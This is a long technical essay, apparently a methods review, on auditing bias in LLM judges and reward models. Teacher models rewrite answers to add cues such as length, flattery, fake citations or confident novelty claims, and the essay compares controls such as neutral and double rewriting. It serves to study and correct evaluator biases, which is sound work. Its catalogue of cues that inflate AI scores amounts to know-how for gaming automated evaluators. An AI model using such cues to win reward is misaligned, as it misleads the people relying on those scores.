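Readers may notice a change in quality that none of these counts detect. Xu and colleagues checked for this in 250 pairs for verbosity and 250 for sentiment, the two biases for which a model rewrote the prose. Three graduate students rated each pair on facts, logic, completeness and overall quality, from 1 (the changed version was much worse) to 5 (it was much better), with 3 meaning that the two were equally good. The average ratings were between 2.94 and 3.02.

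All eight averages passed an equivalence test, which is the right kind of test here. An ordinary test may find no significant difference simply because there is too little data. To pass an equivalence test, the data must show that the average lies within a margin chosen in advance, here 0.30 points of 3.

Whether that margin is small enough depends on the size of the bias. The raters' scale spans four points and the judges' scale nine, so 0.30 points corresponds very roughly to 0.7 points on the judges' scale. When the text claimed that most reviewers disliked an answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored the answer 1.56 points lower, far more than a difference in quality within the margin could explain. But it scored longer answers only about 0.16 points higher, which such a difference could explain. The averages were, however, much closer to 3 than the margin allows.

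Xu and colleagues made a longer and a shorter version of each answer but report only one average for verbosity. If raters slightly preferred the longer versions and slightly disliked the shorter ones, the two effects could cancel out and leave the average close to 3.

The rating protocol also doesn't mention hiding from raters which version was the original. Raters who know that an edit was supposed to preserve quality may be inclined to say that it did.

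Xu and colleagues then had raters compare answers for four other biases, where the only changes were added notes or citations. The averages again stayed close to 3, so the researchers conclude that the judges overreact to these additions. This is plausible, but the raters could see that the texts were otherwise the same, while the judges scored one version at a time. People who saw only the version with a note about bad reviews might have lowered their ratings too.

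In a stricter test, the auditor would hide the labels, randomise the order and ask readers which version is better apart from the cue. If readers chose the perturbed version in half of 250 pairs, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. To compare teachers, the auditor could show readers two rewrites of the same answer, one from each teacher.

Human reviewers can still miss differences that affect a judge. They may not notice that one text is more predictable to a certain model, and if they can't solve the problem, they won't see that a rewrite has made the faulty step harder to find. The auditor has to use neutral rewrites to correct for such changes.

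### Checking every text or only a sample

| | Lai and colleagues | *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 620 answer pairs from JudgeBench | 500 pairs per bias, with human preferences | 4,500 single answers by six models |
| What the generator rewrites | The wrong answer | Both answers, for seven of the 12 biases | The single answer, for three of the seven biases |
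| Check of every text | None in the main run | A second model must still prefer the better answer, for nine biases | None reported |
| Check of a sample | Matching answers and length | Cue and order of quality, in 100 rewrites | Quality, in 250 pairs for each of six biases |

JudgeBiasBench removes the cue from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. The same model rewrites both answers, so its general habits should partly cancel out, which is an advantage over BiasScope.

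Its automatic filter is less convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each changed pair, and the pair stayed in the benchmark only if Gemini agreed with the original human preference. The filter removed 1,120 of 3,500 pairs (32%) for the seven biases that involved rewriting, and 376 of 1,000 pairs (38%) for gender and race, where the only change was a prefix such as "I am a woman". The 32% is therefore weak evidence that rewriting often changed which answer was better.

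A short prefix can't have improved or damaged that many answers, so most of the removals for gender and race must come from ordinary disagreement between Gemini and the human raters, or from the prefix's effect on Gemini. The same causes probably explain many of the removals among the rewritten pairs, so the removal rate doesn't measure answer drift.

The filter also skews the remaining pairs. If a cue misleads Gemini, the filter removes the pair, although the benchmark was designed to collect such cases. Judges that resemble Gemini may therefore look more robust than they are. The remaining pairs also seem easier. On the unmodified pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human preference in 90% to 95% of cases for gender and race, but in only 74% to 80% for the three unfiltered biases.

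The verdicts can also reveal unwanted changes. JudgeBiasBench's main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong, which was 11.4% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. That was 288 verdicts, but another 243 went from wrong to right, even though every cue was supposed to favour the worse answer. The net loss was only 1.5% of the 3,004 pairs. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so chance is unlikely to explain the 243 corrections. Some of the cues may lower the model's scores, or the rewriting may have made other changes that affected the scores more.

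### Do larger models make better edits?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that larger models reliably make cleaner edits, so an auditor who chooses a large teacher can't assume its edits need less checking.

The most relevant figures come from Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, who asked five models to make small edits meant to change a text's correct label, such as turning a positive film review into a negative one. At least two people then labelled each edited text. The table shows how often the edits worked, judging by these labels, with 45 texts for each combination of model, task and method. FIZLE and FLARE are two ways of prompting a model to make these edits.

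| Generator | News topic, FIZLE (%) | News topic, FLARE (%) | Film review, FIZLE (%) | Film review, FLARE (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0 | 77.8 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.4 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.2 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.6 | 86.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 64.4 | 73.3 | 42.2 | 62.2 | 60.6 |

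The largest model in each family had the lowest average, so there is no sign that success rises with size. The 10-point difference between the two Llama models is about two standard errors and may be partly chance. In a third task, about the logical relation between two sentences, every model succeeded every time.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, reports that larger models were consistently better at making edits that changed their own predictions, and that models of all sizes mostly kept their edits local. The two results are compatible because a model can get better at predicting its own reactions without getting better at changing a text in ways other readers recognise. An audit needs the second ability, since the judge is normally a different model from the one making the edits.

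Models of any size have difficulty making the smallest possible edit. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, the share of edits that worked on an income dataset fell from 97.1% to 36.3% when the prompt asked for a minimal change. General ability wasn't clearly related to success, and extra reasoning didn't seem to help.

A small model can still be good enough for some edits. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to put faults into scientific papers. Human annotators found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's argument as intended and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal, so about one in five changed more than necessary.

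None of these experiments asked a model to add a bias cue to a wrong answer, and most of the models whose results are published by size date from 2024. An auditor should test each candidate teacher, whatever its size, on a sample of the actual task.

### When the checker is also a model

Checking thousands of texts by hand is slow, so most auditors will use a language model for at least part of the work. Researchers used to check edited texts with small classifiers such as BERT, but now they often use the same language model that made the edits.

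Wang and colleagues compared 15 such checkers with human readers. The share of edits accepted by even the best checkers differed from the share people accepted by an average of 22.8 percentage points. For the sentence pairs, people accepted every edit, while the checkers accepted between 38% and 86%. But for the film reviews edited with FIZLE, every checker accepted more edits than people did. The human labels were also imperfect, since the annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

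Checkers from a different model family with no extra training on the task most often came closest to the human labels. Checkers with that training did worse, even though they were better at the underlying classification, so a high score on an ordinary benchmark is a poor reason to trust a checker.

A teacher that checks its own texts is likely to repeat its misunderstandings. If it treats scholarly vocabulary as positive, it will label its scholarly rewrites positive. It may also overrate the quality of its own prose. GPT-OSS-120B both checked for answer drift and served as the stronger teacher in the BiasScope comparison. The drift check probably used texts by Qwen2.5-72B, but repeating it on texts by the GPT-OSS teachers would have GPT-OSS-120B checking some of its own work. Self-checking is less of a problem for matching final answers than for judging cues or quality.

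*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* examined this problem in its training set, which GPT-4o both wrote and checked. GPT-4o rejected 11.9% of the texts. A second checker, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its decisions in 83.7% of cases, which the paper takes as evidence that the choice of checker had little effect. However, because most texts pass, two checkers that each rejected 11.9% of them at random would agree 79% of the time, so the 83.7% figure is weak evidence that the two models reject the same texts.

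Planted cases are more informative. The auditor mixes in some untouched wrong answers and some reworded right answers, without telling the checker which they are. The wrong answers give the false-alarm rate *f* and the right answers give the detection rate *h*. Both are needed to correct the estimate of answer drift. For cues, the auditor can plant some texts to which a person has added the cue and others without it.

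The paper on automatic reviewers also used Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, for harmless edits such as switching to British spelling. One of the researchers read ten papers for each type of edit and found no change in meaning. But with only ten papers checked, the failure rate could still be about one in four. If an auditor checked 100 and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%.

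## Measuring what rewriting does on its own

Reading the perturbed texts won't reveal every change that affects a judge, so the auditor also needs to estimate how much the error rate would have changed if the same generator had rewritten the same answers without the target cue. One control that can provide this estimate is a neutral rewrite, in which the generator changes the wording but no cue. Another is double rewriting, in which the generator adds the cue and then removes it, and the auditor compares the two rewrites.

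### Neutral rewrites

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge picks the wrong answer in 42% of the original pairs, 46% after neutral rewrites of the wrong answers, and 50% after rewrites that add the cue. BiasScope's comparison of the last rate with the first would give a bias of 8 points. But 4 of those points appear without the cue, so only the other 4 are due to the cue.

The neutral rewrite mainly captures the generator's common habits, the term *k* in the sum of effects. It also captures any repairs the generator makes regardless of its instructions, and any shift towards 50% caused by more random verdicts. It doesn't capture the side effects of a particular instruction, the term *m*.

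Chance can still affect the remaining 4 points. If 90 of 620 verdicts differ between the two sets of rewrites, the standard error is again about 1.5 points. A difference of 4 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but a difference of 2 easily could.

Adding this control to BiasScope would take about as much computation as testing one more candidate bias, because one set of 620 neutral rewrites could serve as the baseline for every candidate. However, if that set had an unusually low error rate, every candidate would seem to affect the judge more than it does. Averaging the error rates of two or three sets would reduce this risk.

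Rewriting alone can have almost no effect on a judge's accuracy. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. Paraphrasing a passage of about 40 words turned 12 of GPT-4.1's 285 predictions from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. For Claude Sonnet 5, the numbers were 10 and 11. Neither judge's accuracy changed detectably. Both judges were strong and the passages were short, so a weaker judge reading a completely rewritten answer may react differently.

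Controls that change the text in other ways are less informative than a neutral rewrite by the same model. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes rewriting test prompts to look more like requests from real users. According to a simple classifier, the share that looked real rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. When sentences were perturbed at random instead, the share was 15.1%, so arbitrary changes don't explain the rise. But random changes may have little in common with a language model's habits, such as tidying the grammar, and only a neutral rewrite would show what those habits contribute.

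### Matching the amount of editing

A neutral rewrite is a fair baseline only if it changes about as much of the text as the rewrite with the cue, because the amount of rewriting can affect a judge's verdict. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four AI judges had to approve or reject passages in which an edit had altered a claim, for example from "often" to "always". This was either the only edit or part of a broader rewrite. The judges approved the altered claim more often in the broader rewrite, by 23 percentage points for GLM and 60 for DeepSeek, with Qwen and Gemma in between. Among the complete pairs, no judge approved the claim when it was the only edit but rejected it in the broader rewrite.

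DeepSeek rejected a passage when the only change was from "often" to "always". When one broader rewrite included the same change, DeepSeek mentioned it but called it minor and approved the passage. With a checklist, it rejected the broader rewrite too.

The task differs from choosing between two answers, but a similar effect could occur in an audit. If the generator rewords everything around a faulty step, the judge may be more likely to overlook the fault. A neutral rewrite that changes only a few words wouldn't have this effect, so the auditor would count the effect of the heavier rewording as part of the bias.

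Giving every generator the same instruction doesn't solve the problem. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models paraphrased the same kind of text. A valid paraphrase had to share almost no five-word sequences with the original, preserve its content and stay within 15% of its length. Four models clearly met all the requirements, three narrowly missed one, and the study excluded the other four. Of those four, two had kept about three times as much of the original wording as allowed, and two had summarised instead of paraphrasing.

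The rewriting instruction is also hard to word. If an auditor deletes the bias from the prompt that Lai and colleagues used, the teacher's only remaining task is to make the answer clearer and more persuasive. It may then polish the text more than it would when adding a cue, which would make a real bias look too small. If the auditor asks for a plain paraphrase instead, the teacher could polish the text too little, which would make the bias look too large. If the target cue is confidence, a "neutral" rewrite that makes the answer more persuasive may also make it sound more confident.

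Asking for a very thorough paraphrase can also change an answer's meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) had GPT-4.1 reword both answers in each pair with as little overlap as possible. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept their meaning. The exception was an answer to a question that required one specific response, such as the name of a country. Nearly all JudgeBench questions require a specific response, so the neutral prompt should keep BiasScope's rule that the final answer must stay the same word for word.

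Placebo edits, which replace a random passage of the same length, could match the amount of changed text exactly. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) recommends such controls to find out why rewritten documents help a model answer questions. In an audit, however, a random replacement could destroy a step of the reasoning and would then be a poor substitute for a careful rewrite.

A more practical solution is to make neutral rewrites of different strengths and interpolate between their error rates. Suppose light rewrites change 10% of the words and produce an error rate of 43%, while heavy ones change 40% and produce 46%. If the rewrites with the cue change 25% of the words, the matching baseline is about 44.5%. If their error rate is 50%, the estimated bias is 5.5 points. The estimate would have been 7 points with only the light rewrites as the baseline and 4 with only the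 heavy ones.

This still matches only the number of changed words, and two rewrites can change the same number of words in very different ways. Double rewriting tries to avoid the problem by using similar instructions to produce both texts in the comparison.

### How double rewriting works

Reber and colleagues developed double rewriting for reward models in RATE, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for answer *y* to question *x*. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of the answer that has the target cue, and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ a rewrite that lacks it. For an answer that lacks the cue to begin with, the single-rewrite estimate of the cue's effect is

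$$\delta_{\text{single}} = R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,y).$$

The double-rewrite estimate replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

$$\delta_{\text{double}} = R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)).$$

If the generator corrects typos, for instance, both texts in the second formula have correct spelling, so spelling no longer affects the difference.

The full procedure has five steps:

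1. Label each answer according to whether it has the cue.
2. Have the generator rewrite the answer so that the label is reversed.
3. Have it rewrite the result so that the original label applies again.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score without the cue from the score with it.
5. Average the differences separately for answers that originally had the cue and answers that didn't, then combine the two averages in proportion to the size of each group.

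The two averages in the last step can differ because adding a cue to answers that lack it may not have the same effect as removing it from answers that have it. An audit like BiasScope adds cues to wrong answers, most of which presumably lack them, so the relevant average is the one for answers that lack the cue.

### Why the errors cancel

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that collateral changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may correct typos, but it must be as likely to do so when adding the cue as when removing it. The second is that the effect of these changes on the reward simply adds to the cue's effect, as in the earlier formula with *f* and *g*.

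Let *z* stand for the features that rewriting never affects, $\xi'$ for the collateral features after one rewrite, and $\xi''$ for those after two. The expected difference is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\text{double}}] = f(x,1,z) + \mathbb{E}[g(x,\xi')] - f(x,0,z) - \mathbb{E}[g(x,\xi'')].$$

If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, the two terms with *g* cancel, leaving only the effect of the cue, $f(x,1,z) - f(x,0,z)$. The single-rewrite estimate instead contains $\mathbb{E}[g(x,\xi')]$ minus the value of *g* for the original text, and these two need not be equal.

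The changes only need to have the same effect on average, not be the same in each text, because the remaining differences shrink as the number of answers grows.

Besides indifference to direction, the proof requires that the text be, on average, no more polished or damaged after the second rewrite than after the first, even though the second starts from the output of the first. A generator that corrects all typos at once meets this condition, but not one that corrects half of the remaining typos or loses a detail with each rewrite.

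Reber and colleagues say that their assumptions are sufficient conditions, which show that the method can work in principle. Experiments are needed to test whether it works with a given generator.

### Tests with a known answer

In the experiment that added typos only to film reviews starting with a vowel, the true effect of the first letter should be zero. For the review whose reward rose after the typos were corrected, the single-rewrite estimate is

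$$-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0,$$

while the double-rewrite estimate is $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$. A review that started with a consonant and had no added typos scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so both methods gave estimates close to zero.

As Reber and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative. So did the naive estimate, which is just the difference in average reward between reviews that start with a vowel and those that don't. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

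GPT-4o did not always correct the whole text. In one published example, it corrected the opening sentence but left the rest full of typos in both the first and second rewrites. The reward, on a different scale, rose from 0.052 to 0.062 after the first rewrite and stayed there after the second. The errors still cancelled because both rewrites left the same typos in place.

A second test measured the effect of length, using a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model. The classifier rates how positive a text is, so it should respond little to length. Reber and colleagues took about 9,000 film reviews and varied the share of positive reviews that were long, from half to all. The naive estimate changed a lot because it included the effect of sentiment. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation between length and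 sentiment grew, while the double-rewrite estimate didn't.

A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model while making helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The exact effect was unknown, but it should have stayed constant. As before, the naive estimate rose. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and double rewriting was the more stable of the two.

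Double rewriting gave the best results in all three tests, but it was much better than single rewriting only in the test with typos. That test was built around a fault that GPT-4o was known to correct. The gain may be smaller in ordinary texts with fewer typos.

### Results on real reward models

Reber and colleagues then used double rewriting on several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may come mainly from naive comparisons. The developers of one model had tried to remove several biases, including length bias, but by the double-rewrite estimate it had improved less than it seemed.

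The choice of method can reverse the sign of the measured effect of length. In one example, someone asked why shaking one's limbs after stretching feels good. The original answer scored 0.113, a longer version scored 0.127, and GPT-4o's shortened rewrite of the longer version scored 0.138. The longer version scored 0.013 points higher than the original but 0.011 lower than the shortened rewrite. Both rewrites were probably clearer than the original, and the extra length may not have helped.

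The true effect is unknown, however, so a smaller estimate could mean either that double rewriting removed an error or that GPT-4o failed to undo the change it had made. Whether it undid the change is easy to check for length, by counting words, but harder to check for helpfulness.

### When the generator fails on the way back

Even GPT-4o sometimes fails to reverse its own rewrite. In one of the published samples, someone asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer listed five. GPT-4o made the answer less helpful by reducing it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make the answer helpful again, it wrote a friendlier introduction but listed no songs.

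The three versions scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 with a single rewrite but only 0.009 with a double rewrite. The single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth here, because the last version is hardly more helpful than the second. In another sample, an answer about treating anxiety became "There are pills and talking", and the attempt to restore it produced a reply asking the user for more details. That reply scored lower than the unhelpful version, so helpfulness seemed to reduce the reward.

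The first rewrite had removed the information, so the generator would have had to recall or invent it. In an audit, it therefore matters whether the first rewrite adds or removes content. A fake citation is easy to add and then delete. But if the target cue is vagueness, the generator has to remove details from the answer and then restore them. A weak generator will know fewer of these details, so it will presumably fail more often.

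Sometimes the cue doesn't suit the text. Told to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, GPT-4o asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to check for such cases and used only datasets in which the attribute made sense throughout.

### A weak generator in numbers

A weak generator can fail in two ways at once. It may leave some of the cue in the second rewrite, which shrinks the estimate. It may also lose a little more content with each rewrite, so the estimate includes the difference in lost content between the two rewrites.

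In a hypothetical example, a judge errs on 42% of the original pairs, and the cue at full strength would raise this by 6 points. The weak generator's first rewrite adds the cue at 60% of full strength. Its second rewrite, which is meant to remove the cue, leaves a third of that, or 20% of full strength. The first rewrite also tidies the text, which raises the error rate by 1 point. Each rewrite loses some content, which makes the wrong answer look worse and lowers the error rate by 2 points. The table compares this judge with one that doesn't have the bias.

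| | Judge with the bias | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on original pairs (%) | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Error after adding the cue (%) | 44.6 | 41.0 |
| Error after removing it again (%) | 40.2 | 39.0 |
| Error after a neutral rewrite (%) | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Single-rewrite estimate (points) | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Double-rewrite estimate (points) | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Estimate from the neutral rewrite (points) | 3.6 | 0.0 |

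For the judge without the bias, double rewriting produces a spurious bias of 2 points. The wrong answer lost more content in the second rewrite, so the version with the cue looks better by comparison. A comparison with the originals would have shown a slight fall in the error rate, so in this case the control creates the spurious bias it was supposed to remove.

For the judge with the bias, the double-rewrite estimate is 4.4 points, of which 2.4 come from the cue and 2 from the damage. The faults partly offset each other, so the estimate looks reasonable and the auditor would have no reason to suspect either fault.

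The neutral rewrite does better because the generator handles each text only once. It gives 3.6 points, which is the true effect of the cue at the strength the generator achieved. This assumes that the neutral rewrite tidies and damages each text as much as the rewrite with the cue does, which is hard to arrange.

A strong generator can cause the opposite error. If it polishes the answer a little more with each rewrite, the version without the cue ends up more polished, so double rewriting understates the bias.

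Steady damage or polish would cancel if the generator added the cue once more and the auditor compared the average of the two versions that have the cue with the version between them. In the example, the third rewrite would give error rates of 40.6% and 37.0%, and the estimates would be

$$\frac{44.6+40.6}{2}-40.2=2.4 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{41.0+37.0}{2}-39.0=0.$$

The spurious bias disappears. The remaining 2.4 points are still too low because the generator never fully removed the cue. If readers rated the cue strength at 0.6 and 0.2, the auditor can divide 2.4 by the difference, 0.4, to get the full 6 points. But this also multiplies the margin of error by 2.5 and assumes that half the cue has half the effect.

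If the generator makes an answer longer whenever it adds authority and shorter whenever it removes it, the double-rewrite estimate includes the effect of length, and no number of rewrites can solve this. Auditors should therefore compare the two sets of rewrites in length, formatting and grammar before trusting that the effects of these have cancelled.

### What later studies did

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), the most direct later use of double rewriting, tested whether reward models and AI judges prefer answers that are long, neatly structured, full of jargon, flattering or vague. It also used GPT-4o, so its results can't show how well the method works with a weak generator, but its instructions show how easily the two directions of rewriting can differ.

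To make an answer vague, GPT-4o had to mention many aspects without going into detail. To reverse this, it had to pick the most relevant aspect and explain it in greater depth. The second instruction doesn't undo the first, because it produces a narrower answer with new content. To remove jargon, GPT-4o had to use language that a non-expert could easily understand, which may be plainer than the original. The comparison would then be between jargon and unusually simple language.

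The appendix also probably contains a copying error. The instruction printed for undoing added structure is to remove agreeable language, the same as for flattery, with no mention of lists. The experiment itself probably used the correct instruction, because the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, which would be surprising if both versions had kept their lists. In an audit that did use the printed instruction, both versions could contain lists, and a strong preference for lists could almost vanish from the results. A check of the target cue should therefore include the texts from which the generator was supposed to remove it.

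Studies with smaller generators have used single rewrites. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) define bias as a difference between two rewrites of the same answer, one with the attribute and one without. To save money, they used the original answer as the version without the attribute. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all inexpensive models, wrote the version with it.

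This shortcut works only if the original answers lack the attribute, which they did for most of the 17 candidate biases. But one tested attribute was praising vigilance as responsible scepticism, and 33.1% of the original answers to questions about conspiracy theories already did this. Adding it again would have changed those answers little, so the measured effect was probably too small.

Wang and colleagues tried to limit unintended changes with an unusually explicit prompt that told the models not to correct mistakes or make improvements unless the attribute required it. Requiring a bias to appear with several rewriters also guards against changes that only one model tends to make, but not against those common to all of them.

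*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) used an even smaller generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for many of its rewrites. Its method combines the scores of a panel of judges. It measures how the scores change when a rewrite alters surface features such as formatting or length, then gives less weight to the patterns that respond most. On five of six datasets where the panel chose between two options, it was more accurate than the best competing method, by up to 5.3 points.

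So a small model's single rewrites can be good enough to improve a panel of judges. But unintended changes matter less for this task than for an audit. If the rewriter accidentally makes the prose more fluent, the panel also learns to ignore fluency, which may be just as desirable. An auditor testing whether a judge is biased towards long answers has to measure the effect of length separately from that of fluency.

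Shin and Sala also prove an upper bound on the error of their estimate. The bound depends on the sum of two errors, one from having too few pairs and one from imperfect rewrites, divided by the size of the effect they are looking for. More pairs reduce only the first error. Likewise, in an audit, rewriting more answers does not remove a generator's systematic faults, which matter most when the real bias is small.

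### Double rewriting for pairwise judges

Reber and colleagues note that their method also works for judges that compare two answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, gave the judge two rewrites of the same answer, one with the cue and one without, and counted how often it preferred the one with the cue. Because GPT-4o had written both rewrites, any general preference for its prose should have cancelled out, even when GPT-4o was the judge.

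Most of these questions had no right answer, so preferring one version wasn't necessarily a mistake. People therefore compared the same texts too. AI judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

In an audit based on JudgeBench, both versions of the rewritten answer are wrong. A direct comparison would show which one the judge likes better, but not whether the cue can make it reject a right answer. For this, the auditor should compare each version with the untouched right answer, in both orders. Let $\tilde{D}_{1}$ be the pairs in which the wrong answer has the cue, and $\tilde{D}_{10}$ the pairs after the generator has removed it again. The estimate is

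$$\mathrm{Err}(\tilde{D}_{1}) - \mathrm{Err}(\tilde{D}_{10}).$$

Here too, a judge's preference for a related generator's writing should largely cancel out, because the generator has rewritten the wrong answer in both sets and the right answer is the same in both.

Double rewriting doesn't solve the problem that effects may not add up when a judge only names a winner. If a cue raises the log-odds of picking the wrong answer by 0.5, a probability of 10% rises to about 15%, but a probability of 50% rises to 62%. A generator that polishes every answer therefore changes how many percentage points the cue adds, even if the effect of the polish cancels out.

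If a judge reports probabilities, the auditor can calculate the effect in log-odds for each pair. When a judge only names a winner, the estimate describes the cue's effect on answers rewritten by this generator, which may differ from its effect on the originals.

### Rewriting in both directions from the original

The generator can make two separate rewrites of the original answer, one with more of the cue and one with less, instead of rewriting it twice in a row. Each text then goes through the generator only once, so damage can't build up. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 120 scientific papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed six aspects of the writing in both directions, and five AI reviewers scored the results on a conference's rating scale. The table shows the average change from the original.

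| Aspect of the writing | Change with more of it | Change with less of it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Confident claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Broad framing of the results | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Emphasis on the paper's contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complex vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

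Papers gained 0.19 when rewrites claimed novelty more confidently, and the same amount when rewrites put more emphasis on contributions. But papers also gained slightly when rewrites played down their contributions, so part of the gain from emphasizing them probably came from the rewriting itself. The difference between rewriting a paper to have more of a feature and rewriting it to have less is almost four times as large for confident claims of novelty as for emphasis on contributions.

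The design requires a cue that can be both increased and decreased. A generator can make an answer more confident or more hesitant, but it can't remove citations from an answer that has none. The difference between the two rewrites also covers a wider range than the step from the original to the version with the cue. For novelty, most of that difference comes from the penalty for cautious claims, so it would be wrong to report 0.54 as the gain from sounding more confident.

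Comparing two rewrites also avoids a statistical problem. Li and colleagues found that papers with low original scores from an AI reviewer tended to score higher after rewriting, while those with high original scores tended to score lower. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, papers that Qwen 3.5 Flash had scored 8 or more lost 0.43 points on average even when the rewrite was meant to help them, and papers it had scored 4 or 5 gained 0.77 points when the rewrite was meant to hurt them.

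Some of this must be regression to the mean. A score that is unusually high by chance will probably be lower the next time, whatever happens to the text. An audit that uses only pairs the judge originally got right, as JudgeBiasBench's main measure does, has the same problem, because verdicts can then change only for the worse. Running neutral rewrites through the same measure would show how many verdicts would have changed without the cue.

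## Designing a comparison of teachers that can answer the question

To show whether weaker teachers add spurious biases, an experiment has to change the teacher and nothing else. When Lai and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-OSS-20B, the list of candidate biases changed too, and they had no neutral rewrites to show what each model changes in every text it rewrites. In two other studies, several models wrote perturbations for the same fixed list of changes. Neither study was designed to compare weak and strong teachers, but their results show what a better design needs.

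### An audit with three teachers

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues had a language model propose features that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B might wrongly favour, and tested them with rewritten answers. A feature counted as a bias if Skywork-V2-8B scored answers higher with it but Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgment, preferred them without it. GPT-5 mini wrote all the perturbations during the search. In the final test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote their own.

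The final test required at least two of the three teachers to agree. If $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le p_{(3)}$ are the three teachers' p-values in order of size, the combined value is

$$p = 2\,p_{(2)},$$

which is small only if at least two teachers produced the effect. Wang and colleagues multiplied the result by 17, because they were testing 17 candidates, and required it to be below 0.01. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

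The table shows the average change in reward for seven of the candidates, assuming the paper lists its results in the same order as the teachers.

| Feature added to the answer | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Passed for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closing phrase "Hope this helps!" | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | No |
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Yes |
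| A short quotation from an official, with no source | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory | 1.73 | 2.08 | −0.17 | Yes |
| Common mistakes that get wrongdoers caught | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Vocabulary from cognitive psychology | 2.22 | 0.42 | 0.24 | No |
| Long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos | 6.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 | No |

The teachers' results were most similar when the feature left little choice of wording. All three got nearly the same result for the closing phrase and the triple spaces, which a simple program could have added. Their results differed most for long bullet points, which each teacher had to fill with its own content. An auditor who used only GPT-5 mini would have reported long bullet points as the reward model's strongest bias, but the effect almost disappeared when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the text.

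Averaged over all 17 candidates, the reward rose by 2.0 with GPT-5 mini, 1.3 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.8 with Grok 4.1 Fast. This doesn't show that GPT-5 mini writes the best perturbations, because it was the only teacher during the search, so candidates that suited its habits were more likely to reach the final test. Using new questions in the final test doesn't remove this advantage, since GPT-5 mini still had the same habits.

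The rule also lets a bias pass when the results from one teacher don't support it. For three of the ten biases that passed, the 95% interval with Grok 4.1 Fast included zero.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check the rewrites for the intended feature. It found the feature in 77% of the rewrites meant to add long bullet points and in more than 90% of those for every other candidate feature. It also rated how little else had changed, giving 9 or 10 out of 10 to 95% of Haiku's rewrites, 97% of Grok's and 99% of its own. In another check, a language model was given the original and the rewrite and had to guess which feature the teacher had added. In 93% of cases, its guess meant essentially the same as the real description. The edits therefore seem to have been fairly clean, although GPT-5 mini was partly rating its own rewrites.

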